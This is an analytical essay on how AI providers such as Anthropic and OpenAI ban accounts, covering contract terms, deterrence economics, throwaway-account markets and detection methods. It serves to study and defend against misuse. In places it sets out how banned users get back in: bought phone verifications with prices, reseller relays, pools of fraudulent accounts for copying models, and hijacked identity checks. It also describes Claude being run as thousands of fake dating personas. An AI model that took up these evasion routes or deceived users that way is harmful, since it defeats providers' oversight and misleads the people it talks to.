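# Account termination as a way for AI companies to enforce their rules

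## What a provider can cut off, and on what grounds

Account termination is when a company permanently closes a customer's account. Banks and social networks have done this for years. Companies that sell access to advanced AI models now do it too, for instance to people who use the models to write malware or to firms that try to copy the models.

A provider is a company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) and gives or sells access to it. Two of the largest, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish the rules under which they cut people off. A revocation is any withdrawal of access that a provider has already granted, and termination, or a ban, is the most drastic kind. How much a ban achieves depends first on how the person was reaching the model.

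### Routes to a model

Most people have a consumer account, which they use through a website or an app, sometimes with a monthly subscription. Software developers use an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. Each request carries a secret key that identifies the account to charge, and a request and its reply together make one exchange. An employer can buy a workspace, a company account that gives staff their own logins. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their cloud platforms. Many people use a model without an account at its provider, through someone else's product, such as a shop's help desk. In that case, the product's maker holds the key.

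Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people on all of these routes, including the end users of products that contain Claude, but Anthropic has more power to enforce it on some routes than on others. It issues consumer accounts, workspaces and API keys, so it can close them itself. One contract covers individual plans, and another covers the API and workspaces. Customers on a cloud platform usually sign up with the cloud company and pay it, so Anthropic may need that company's help to shut out a single customer. When someone uses a third-party app, the provider sees the developer's key and may not know who typed the request.

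Providers deal with this by holding the customer between them and the end users responsible. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated text that a newer agreement appears to have replaced, a business customer is responsible for everything its end users do and may not sell or transfer its keys. OpenAI can suspend the customer or a single end user. This arrangement can affect people who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a few users can cause a developer to get a warning even if the rest follow the rules. An employee in good standing may likewise log in to find the whole organization on hold.

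Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an account opened with a work email address may become part of the employer's business account. The employer's administrator can then restrict or remove access without any decision by OpenAI.

### Why downloaded models are out of reach

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. With a hosted model, the file stays on machines that the provider or a cloud partner runs. Users send text and get text back, and the machine checks their login or key before it responds. To revoke access, the provider has to do little more than cancel the key, and the next request fails.

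The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer cannot cut these users off by cancelling a key or refusing requests. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, take down the download page or go to court, but copies already downloaded will keep working. A company that hosts an open-weight model can close accounts on its own service, but the customer can run the same weights elsewhere.

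Even with a hosted model, revoking access only prevents future use. A user who generated code last week still has it. This matters most for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A company might ask a strong model a million questions, save the replies, and train its own weaker model on the questions and replies until it answers much like the strong one.

Distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and a provider can allow customers some of it. OpenAI's Business Terms, for example, allowed customers to use its outputs to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they kept those models to themselves. Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale copying of a provider's model without permission. A ban partway through stops further replies, but the copier keeps those already saved.

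### From a refused request to a refused customer

The mildest thing a provider can do is decline to answer. Anthropic's automatic safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them, but according to its *Usage Policy* a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This is sensible, since a security engineer and a criminal hacker can ask the same question. Users in fields such as security can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

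Sanctions proper begin with a warning, followed by rate limits, which cut the number or speed of requests, then suspension, a temporary or provisional loss of access, and finally termination. Anthropic lists nearly all of these in one clause: it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are vaguer. Breaking or circumventing the rules "may mean you lose access to our systems or experience other penalties". Neither company promises consumers that it will apply these sanctions in order. OpenAI gives warnings for "certain policy violations", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow termination without notice.

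Providers sometimes suspend accounts without accusing the holder of wrongdoing. OpenAI may lock an account because it suspects that someone else has broken into it, or deactivate one because the holder did not complete an identity or age check.

Termination can also cost customers money. Anthropic gives no refund to subscribers it cuts off for a violation. For business customers, the interruption is likely to cost more, and a firm whose product depends on Claude bears that risk alone. Anthropic's Commercial Terms exclude liability for any loss of data or profits that follows from a suspension, according to an excerpt preserved by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies.

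A provider can go further than closing an account and refuse to serve an organization at all, whichever employee signs up and by whichever route. Anthropic's policy supports this by forbidding anyone to give access to a "person or entity" that it has banned. OpenAI reserves a broader right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

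Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how sure they must be before they act against a user. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's sanctions clause began "If we learn that you have violated", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). It now begins "If we suspect that you may have violated". The clause covers both warnings and permanent bans, and suspicion seems a fair threshold for a warning but a low one for a permanent ban. In practice the change may matter less than it looks, because under the consumer terms Anthropic need only "believe" a breach has occurred, and it also reserves the right to suspend anyone's access at any time. OpenAI's consumer terms use a firmer verb, allowing it to suspend or terminate access if it "determines" that a user broke the rules, that the law requires the step, or that the use could cause risk or harm. The third ground requires no breach, and the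 word "could" gives OpenAI broad discretion.

### Five grounds for termination

The companies' rulebooks list dozens of prohibitions under headings that differ from company to company. These prohibitions fall into five groups, based on what the provider objects to: harmful use, fraud, competing use, location or ownership, and abuse of the model itself.

Both companies' longest list of prohibitions covers harmful use, including weapons, attacks on computer systems, sexual material involving children, covert surveillance, and scams. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes some of the newest wording to misuse the company had observed over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. What is allowed depends heavily on the user. Anthropic permits security testing with the consent of the system's owner, and may agree different restrictions with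 government customers. OpenAI allows national security work that it has reviewed and approved. Jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, belongs in this category because it is the usual first step towards a forbidden output. Both companies prohibit it even when no harm follows, and OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which on its face includes testing by well-meaning researchers.

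Providers can also terminate an account for defrauding them, such as by paying with a stolen card, giving false registration details or creating accounts by automation. Scams against third parties count as harmful use instead. Anthropic includes ban evasion among its rules on fraud, which makes a ban apply to the person and not only to an email address. A banned user may not open a new account or use someone else's, and an account holder may not let a banned person use theirs.

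Customers can lose access for using a service to compete with its provider, even if they are honest and do no harm. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid the use of outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The newer usage policies specify that the prohibition covers training data, scoring rubrics, practice environments, rankings, rewards and the filtering of someone else's data. It also applies to contractors who never train the resulting model. Customers may still do research, benchmarking and ordinary product development within those limits.

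Anthropic's usage policy forbids using outputs to train any AI model without authorization, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. A student who trains a small spam filter on Claude's answers without permission has therefore broken the rule, even though this isn't what people usually mean by illicit distillation. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, also forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that clause could cover a firm that builds a programming assistant on Claude, since Anthropic sells one too. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to drive away such customers, but the wording lets it decide whether to enforce the clause against them.

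OpenAI's safety reason for its rule is that training on outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a good reason, but it does not explain why the rule covers only substitutes for OpenAI's own products. The commercial motive is a simpler explanation for that limit.

A provider can cut off customers because of where they are or who owns them. Both companies exclude countries under American embargo and people on sanctions lists, as the law requires. Anthropic chooses to go further. It serves only the countries on its own list, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also excludes organizations more than half owned by companies from places such as China, wherever those organizations operate.

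The fifth ground is new, and of the two companies only Anthropic has it. Since 12 November 2026 its usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that the company intends the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and the testing and study of models are exempt. The rule is a precaution, because Anthropic describes itself as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status, meaning whether Claude's interests matter in their own right.

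Anthropic's rule against abusing its models does not explicitly mention banning users, as Sood (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, although several headlines said the company was banning people who bully its chatbot. The main response is for Claude to end the conversation, an ability Anthropic first gave to two of its models in August 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that the user can then start another. The policy's general sanctions clause covers every rule in it, so Anthropic could still terminate accounts for breaking this one. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, noted that it is unclear how the company will tell gratuitous cruelty from frustration.

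### A contract doing the work of a law

A provider that terminates an account on any of the five grounds is enforcing a contract. Anthropic calls its consumer terms "a contract between you and Anthropic", and they include its usage policy. A company can stop serving a customer who broke the terms without going to a judge, and it needs only as much proof as the terms require. This is why it can ban someone quickly and on a low threshold of suspicion. Because the ban rests on a contract, the company can take away little beyond its own service, and its decision doesn't bind other providers. Someone banned by Anthropic can open a ChatGPT account the same day, unless OpenAI has its own reasons to refuse.

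A criminal law binds everyone in its territory. The state has to prove the offence in public, and the penalty applies whichever service the offender uses. Some conduct, such as ransomware, breaks both the criminal law and a provider's rules. Cruelty to a chatbot breaks Anthropic's contract but almost certainly doesn't break any statute. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements".

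Anthropic reserves the right to give police what users type, and both companies report sexual abuse of children. Anthropic's consumer terms also have users agree in advance that a court may order them to stop certain breaches. But a ban is the most readily available measure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles serious misuse, and the step labelled "Disrupt" consists of banning the accounts involved. The company informs governments "when relevant". If the offender is an extortionist in a country whose police will not act, losing the account may be the only penalty they face.

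## Three ways a ban could work: deterrence, incapacitation and added cost

A ban can reduce misuse in three ways. Deterrence keeps some people from ever misusing a model, because they expect to lose their account if they do. Incapacitation stops others who would like to carry on but cannot get back in. The rest open another account and continue, so the ban only makes their use of the model more expensive. This added cost gets less attention than the other two effects, but it probably matters most when the banned user is determined and accounts are cheap.

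Deterrence works only if people know the rule, think the provider is likely to notice a breach, and mind losing the account. Incapacitation can work whatever people believe, but the provider has to recognize banned users who return under another name, and those users must have no good substitute, such as a competitor's model or an open-weight one. A ban adds cost only if getting a new account takes money or effort. The provider also has to close each account before the user has done so much with it that having to replace it hardly matters.

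Deterrence and incapacitation are terms from the study of crime, and a ban is much weaker than a prison sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin defines incapacitation as the crimes that prison averts by physically isolating the offender. A provider can lock an account, but it can't isolate the account's owner in this way. In *Deterrence*, a book chapter on criminal justice reform, Nagin also distinguishes the threat of punishment from the experience of it. People who have been in prison seem no less likely to reoffend than people given milder sentences, and perhaps slightly more likely. Bans could have a similar effect, since a banned user has learned a little about what the provider notices.

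### When the threat of a ban is enough

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment times its severity. If p is the probability, S the severity in dollars and g the gain in dollars, the offender refrains when

p × S > g

This simple form assumes that people see no difference between losing $10 for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. A smaller expected loss is enough to deter people who dislike risk.

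Suppose a scammer expects to make $50 with the help of a chatbot and sees a one-in-ten chance of a ban. The threat of a ban works only if losing the account would cost the scammer more than $500. A legislature could raise a fine to that level, but a provider can't raise the penalty in the same way, because the banned user can buy another account. If an equally good one costs $10, the scammer loses about $10, plus perhaps some unused credit and an hour's work. The price of a replacement therefore limits S, the loss from a ban. Even if a ban were certain (p = 1), it would not deter this scammer, who would be spending $10 to make $50.

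Quick detection might still prevent the scam if the provider closes the account before the scammer earns anything from it. The ban then works by removing the gain, so a scammer who thinks the next account will last longer has good reason to try again.

The same ban is severe for someone who cannot replace the account. A freelance programmer may have signed up under a real name with their only bank card, and may have clients who expect work at the speed Claude allows. A company with a product built on Claude could lose its customers. If an account is worth $20,000 to its holder, a 1% chance of a ban outweighs any gain of less than $200 from breaking the rules. So the threat works best on people with one real identity and something to lose, who also suffer most when the provider bans them by mistake. Criminals with a stock of throwaway accounts have the least to fear. But the threat can still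 deter established companies, which have something to lose and may also be tempted to break the rules by training a competing model on a provider's outputs.

In Becker's condition, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. Research on crime does not support this. In an earlier review, Nagin (2013) reported that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest one at most. The later chapter attributes deterrence mainly to the certainty of being caught, rather than to what happens afterwards.

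Most of the studies behind the finding compare a heavy punishment with a heavier one, so I think the evidence is too narrow to show that providers should concentrate on catching people and not worry about how much a ban hurts.

Florida teenagers did not measurably change their behaviour when they turned 18 and became subject to adult courts. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one. But in a randomized trial on court fines, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, gave people a powerful incentive to pay what they owed.

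Nagin concludes from such studies that adding to a light punishment deters a good deal, but adding to a severe one deters very little. Losing $10 is a very light punishment, so increasing it should still deter people. A provider might therefore deter as many people by making it more expensive to come back as by catching more offenders.

Arrest also has consequences that no court imposes, such as the disapproval of family and friends or the loss of a job, and these may partly explain why certainty matters so much. A ban is usually a private matter between a user and a company, so other people may never find out about it unless the company names the user publicly.

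### One person, many accounts

Incapacitation fails when one person can pass as many. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work such as storing files. These networks often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one bad machine cannot destroy it, but the protection fails if they are really one machine under several names.

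Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network could realistically meet. For example, a network could require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest one can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten machines. And unless all newcomers have to solve their puzzles at the same moment, even a weak machine can register repeatedly by solving one puzzle after another.

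An AI provider is better placed than these computers because it decides who gets an account and can ask for a passport. But a provider that asks only for a phone number relies on the phone company, which can confirm that the number works but not that it is the owner's only one. Providers also check sign-ups one at a time, so the same equipment can pass the check repeatedly, like Douceur's weak machine.

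There is now good data on what it costs to get past a phone check. Vendors with racks of SIM cards receive the platform's text message on a customer's behalf and pass on the code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks daily prices at some of the largest vendors, for more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gave these average prices for one verification in the year to July 2025:

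| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, a typical verification costs about 50 cents, and vendors sell them for platforms including OpenAI.

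Buying a phone verification does not always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the first vendor's use of virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Heavy use of an AI model usually requires a means of payment as well. Still, a phone check alone will not keep out a banned user with a few dollars to spend.

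### What a ban adds to the price of an exchange

If banned users can buy their way back in, the next thing to work out is how much that costs them. Suppose that a new account costs c dollars, handles q exchanges a day and lasts L days before the provider bans it. Over its life it handles q × L exchanges. Spreading the price of the account over them gives

added cost per exchange = c / (qL)

The table assumes, for illustration, that an account costs $10 and handles 850 exchanges a day. The last two columns also assume someone wants a million exchanges in total.

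| Time before the ban | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange | Accounts needed | Total cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 8,500 | 0.12 cents | about 120 | about $1,200 |
| One day | 850 | 1.2 cents | about 1,200 | about $12,000 |
| One hour | about 35 | 28 cents | about 28,000 | about $280,000 |

How much this added cost matters depends on what an exchange is worth to the buyer. If the provider normally charges 3 cents per exchange, bans after ten days raise the price by about 4%, which someone serious about copying a model would hardly notice. Bans after an hour make each exchange about ten times as expensive.

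A provider can raise c with stricter sign-up checks, lower q with rate limits, or shorten L by finding accounts sooner. Halving the life of an account has the same effect as doubling its price, but providers probably have more room to shorten L than to raise c. Cutting L from ten days to an hour multiplies the added cost by 240. To get the same result through price, a provider would have to raise the cost of an account from $10 to $2,400, which few honest customers would pay.

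The formula is only a rough guide, and it suits cases where someone needs a great many exchanges, such as copying a model. An extortionist who wants a ransom note and some help with code may need only forty, which they can get in an afternoon. That person buys one account at most, and by the time it is banned the next morning, they already have what they need.

How fast an offender uses an account can also affect how long it lasts. If a provider looks for unusual volume, an offender can send fewer requests through each account, and each may then last longer. If the provider always notices after 5,000 exchanges, the added cost is 0.2 cents per exchange at any speed, and an offender in a hurry can run more accounts at once.

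Some accounts come with credit or other benefits, whose value should be subtracted from c. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* described sellers who offer access at 70% to 90% below the standard subscription price. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the subject. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, which also drew on Okta's research, reported that sellers exploit sign-up bonuses and credits for start-ups. If a $10 account comes with $15 of credit, the credit exceeds the price, and the formula overstates what the ban costs the buyer.

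Other omissions make the formula's estimate too low. If only one in four purchased accounts works and the seller gives no refunds, each working account costs four times the advertised price. The formula also leaves out the labour of setting up accounts and the interruption to the user's work when a provider closes hundreds of linked accounts on the same day. That interruption may matter more than money to someone with a deadline. Harm to other users is missing too. Faster bans generally rest on less evidence, so more of them will hit people who did nothing wrong.

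### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

Studies of other online services give better measurements of what happens after a cut-off. Some of these studies cover "booters", websites that typically charge $10 to $20 a month to flood targets with internet traffic until they go offline. Many of the targets are people playing online games.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted against these sites. They had five years of records from decoy servers that attackers had unwittingly used, and the running totals that booters publish about themselves. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal changes and the general upward trend. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, which coincided with police operations,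 court cases and the closure of a marketplace.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses used by booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for payment, and announced three arrests. Attacks then ran about a third below the predicted level for ten weeks. After HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section in 2016, attacks were 30% below the predicted level for 13 weeks. After a single big booter, Webstresser, was removed, attacks dropped by 21% for three weeks. Some of the blocked activity moved elsewhere, which is known as displacement. After the FBI's operation, the one major booter still running ended up with about 60% of the market. Collier and colleagues are cautious about saying that the interventions caused these changes, because they had no control group and other events could have contributed.

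They also doubt that these drops were deterrence in Becker's sense. They think many people used booters in the belief that doing so was harmless and practically legal, and that police action undermined this belief. Their best evidence is a campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency, which bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. During the six months of the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped rising while attacks on American ones kept going up. A clear warning from an AI provider might likewise stop a user who doesn't know that jailbreaking is against the rules, but it is much less likely to stop a ransomware gang.

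A later crackdown had a shorter effect. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, followed two waves of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized the addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half came back, after a median of one day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. In May 2023 police seized another 13 addresses. All of those booters returned, after a median of two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. Yet the returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before.

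A booter can buy a new web address in minutes, but winning back customers who knew the old one takes longer. Most banned AI users have no customers, so this part of the evidence does not apply to them. It applies much better to resellers, which sell access to models through their own accounts and need buyers to find them. PayPal's action against booters is an even closer parallel, because a private company was closing accounts. According to earlier research that Collier and colleagues summarize, only 11% of customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, but vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

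The effect of banning a well-known social media figure also depends on the person's name. Followers are attached to the person, so a new account under a false name is of little use, and one under the real name is easy to spot. A chatbot user has no audience to lose, and a new anonymous account works as well as the old one.

### Throwaway accounts on Twitter

Fake Twitter accounts are closer to what a banned AI user needs, because buyers treat them as disposable. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 of these accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and sellers filled 90% of orders within three days.

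The researchers worked out how each seller's software made up names and filled in the sign-up form, and used these patterns to find several million more accounts. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the fraudulent accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including unsold stock. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts, and 90% of them no longer worked on arrival. Two weeks later they ordered another 6,879, of which 54% no longer worked. List prices hardly changed, but a buyer without a refund would have paid about ten times the old price for each working account just after the suspensions, and roughly twice the old price two weeks later. The real increase was probably smaller, since some sellers replaced accounts that failed.

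Before this operation, Twitter had mostly caught accounts by what they did, such as posting links to spam. It eventually suspended only 8% of the unused accounts that the researchers bought. Sellers could therefore hold accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. AI providers that ban accounts only after misuse will also struggle to catch accounts held in reserve.

Stricter sign-up checks had a clearer effect on price. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without one. Phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts without a phone check. The Cambridge figures suggest that phone checks have since become cheap to pass in many countries, so companies may need to replace their sign-up checks every few years.

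In more recent tests, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought fake engagement on seven platforms. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the centre identified, the highest average rate in its series of tests, but fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy.

An AI provider has one advantage over Twitter in keeping banned users out. Frontier models are expensive to run, so the provider can require payment for heavy use, and stolen or borrowed payment details are harder to get in bulk than email addresses.

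In other respects AI providers have a harder task. Spam is public and its recipients can report it, whereas requests to a chatbot are private. And a spammer who wants to reach Twitter's users has to get back onto Twitter, while someone banned from Claude can turn to another model.

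## How providers find accounts and decide to close them

Because requests to a chatbot are private, an AI provider has to find most misuse itself. Anthropic divides the work into six steps. It detects suspicious activity, investigates it, attributes it to someone "where the evidence allows", bans the accounts, improves its safeguards and shares what it has learned. Some leads come from intelligence partners and public sources. Many bans presumably skip investigation and attribution, since a provider can close an account for an obvious breach without knowing who is behind it.

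Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not representative of ordinary bans.

### What software can notice

A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. It can check every request within moments, which no human team could do. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognize attempts to copy Claude using its replies. When the company is confident that a set of requests belongs to a copying campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts that sent them.

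A classifier checks only the text it is given, so it can miss harm that occurs elsewhere. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026. The studio told its users that they were talking to humans and charged them for more messages. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange.

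Intent is also hard to judge in scientific work. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and a system for optimizing toxins, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. The same atlas could help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, a violation that is much easier to establish than intent to harm. The official reason for a ban may therefore not be the provider's main concern.

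Providers also look at metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the time, the network address and the account that sent it. Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to Claude. Anthropic does not publish a list of signals, but one case suggests what they include. An account had helped to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Its operator had opened it shortly before with a randomly generated email address, ran it through anonymizing servers in the United States, and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

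None of these signals concerned viruses. The account turned out to be a relay that a reseller used to give more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it within days, and one of them spent about an hour on the grant application.

Providers can use shared traces to link one account to a group, but most traces are weak evidence on their own. Suppose one in 100 unrelated accounts would match a suspect's network, one in 100 the suspect's type of payment card, and one in 100 the wording of the suspect's instructions. If these matches were independent, only one unrelated account in a million would match on all three, but often they aren't. Colleagues at an honest firm may share an office network, a company card and templates, so they can look like one person with many accounts.

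### Working out who is behind the accounts

Human investigators then read the activity to understand what the users were doing. In the venom case, information the researcher had shared with Claude revealed that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. Anthropic also identified two members of a hacking group in Hunan province as undergraduates, and knew that one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a named security company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found this out, but people who ask a chatbot for career help may well tell it where they study and where they are applying.

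Anthropic's investigators no longer rely on how complicated an attack is to judge who is behind it. Only a government or a well-funded gang could once run a complicated attack, but AI now lets a lone hacker do work that recently took a skilled team.

Anthropic states more confidence in some attributions than in others. It attributes several copying campaigns to particular Chinese laboratories "with high confidence". For a group of Russian-speaking spies, it says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Outsiders can check little of this because the prompts stay with Anthropic. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories it names, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

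The person misusing an account can also be someone other than its owner. When hackers steal a company's API key, their requests appear in the provider's records as the company's own. The sensible response is then to cancel the key and warn the customer, who is at most at fault for losing the key.

### One account, one person or one organization

To close a single account, a provider needs evidence that someone used it to break the rules. To close all of a person's accounts, it must also show that the same person controls them. To ban an organization, it must also show that the people involved were acting for the organization, because a student, for example, can write malware on a university network without acting for the university.

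Banning a group of accounts at once does more damage to a determined offender than banning them one at a time. Suppose an operator has 5,000 accounts that cost $10 each and last ten days. If the provider bans them one at a time, the operator replaces about 500 a day, at a daily cost of $5,000, and can keep working. If the provider closes all 5,000 on the same morning, replacing them costs $50,000, the same as ten days of single bans, but the operator loses all access at once and has to find thousands of new accounts quickly. A group ban can also catch accounts that the operator was keeping in reserve.

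Anthropic has adopted this approach to proxy services. It says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organization and then act against the whole organization, rather than ban accounts individually. In the dating case, it banned many throwaway company accounts and the accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Knowing the organization's name lets a provider reject later sign-ups by its staff or subsidiaries, even if the new accounts share no technical traces with the old ones.

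Finding one group of accounts may not be enough. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing a shared pool interrupts everyone who uses it, but the provider would be wrong to blame one company for all of the traffic.

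Attribution takes time, during which the misuse may continue. If a provider bans the first account it finds, the operator learns that something gave it away and may change its other accounts. Watching for another week to map the whole network gives the operator another week of answers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so even a short delay could let an operator collect millions more answers. A provider may have no time to wait when an extortionist needs only one afternoon.

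An organization-level ban also makes a mistake more harmful, because a wrong attribution can shut out a whole workforce. A provider can reduce that risk by suspending the suspect accounts first and waiting for better evidence before banning the whole organization. It can also ask the users who they are.

### Asking for identification

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran. Users who fail the check lose their accounts. Most honest customers may never face it, but anyone the software flags by mistake has to hand over personal documents or lose their account too.

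In its description of the check, Anthropic does not say which documents it accepts. Its September 2026 privacy policy covers facial images, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas. That would fit the common method of comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity card, but the summary does not state their purpose.

OpenAI introduced a different kind of check for API customers in April 2025. Developers may have to verify their organization with a government-issued ID from a supported country to use some of its most advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year, which makes it harder for one person to pose as many customers. Developers who decline can still use OpenAI's other models, a milder penalty than Anthropic's.

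Some checks give users access to something and don't depend on any suspicion of wrongdoing. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* notes that the rules in force since November 2026 include a Cyber Verification Program for security research that could help attackers or defenders. A legitimate researcher gains something from such a check, unlike a user who has to prove their identity just to keep an existing account.

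Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to set up, because an operator needs a different person or set of documents for each one. But they only identify who passed the check, not who types the requests afterwards. Criminals have also learned to get through similar checks on other services. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated parts of the identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks, then took over their verified sessions and captured their documents.

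The theft of those documents also gives honest users a reason to object, since a face can't be replaced as easily as an email address. A provider that links a passport to an account knows who is asking about illness, debts or politics, so whistleblowers and dissidents may stay away. The check also excludes people who have no current document, or whose document comes from a country the provider doesn't accept, even if they have lived elsewhere for years. A passport also shows its holder's nationality, which matters if a government tells the provider whom to exclude.

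Anthropic asks only suspicious users for identity documents, which spares most people the intrusion but depends on good detection. Checking everyone at sign-up would catch more banned users, but it would also collect far more documents from people who had done nothing wrong.

### What zero retention and cloud platforms hide

Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after answering. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want one. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, and its billing records show how much the customer used the model. But investigators cannot read earlier exchanges when a new lead arrives.

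Zero retention leaves a provider without text to review, which is a serious loss when the evidence lies in a pattern of activity. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity that it associates with the institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and a few with possible military uses. Telling them apart requires text that someone can read. Anthropic says state-linked researchers "routinely" evade its controls, and it lists abuse of zero retention among their methods. It considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely.

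Anthropic has already reduced the privacy it offers with its strongest generally available models. The Monexus' *Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Architecture of AI Gatekeeping* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 required 30-day retention of every prompt and output, and that developers revolted within hours. The article, which is hostile to the company, also claimed that the release pushed American biotechnology firms towards Chinese open-weight models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) listed Fable's data retention, disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth.

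A provider that keeps more data to catch abusers may lose honest customers to services that keep none. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, notes that American hosting companies offer Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, with zero data retention.

For customers on a cloud platform, Anthropic may also lack the names and card details that would link one account to another, because the cloud company holds them. Amazon has long promised users of Bedrock, its platform for hosted models, that the models' makers do not see their prompts. Amazon therefore has to look for misuse itself or give the model's maker enough information to act. Someone Anthropic has banned from its own service may look like a new customer to the cloud company unless the two companies compare records.

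### Warning other companies

Operators often use several models at once, so one provider may find evidence of misuse on another's service. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded review in their stores. Without such warnings, the studio could have replaced Claude and kept the rest of its system.

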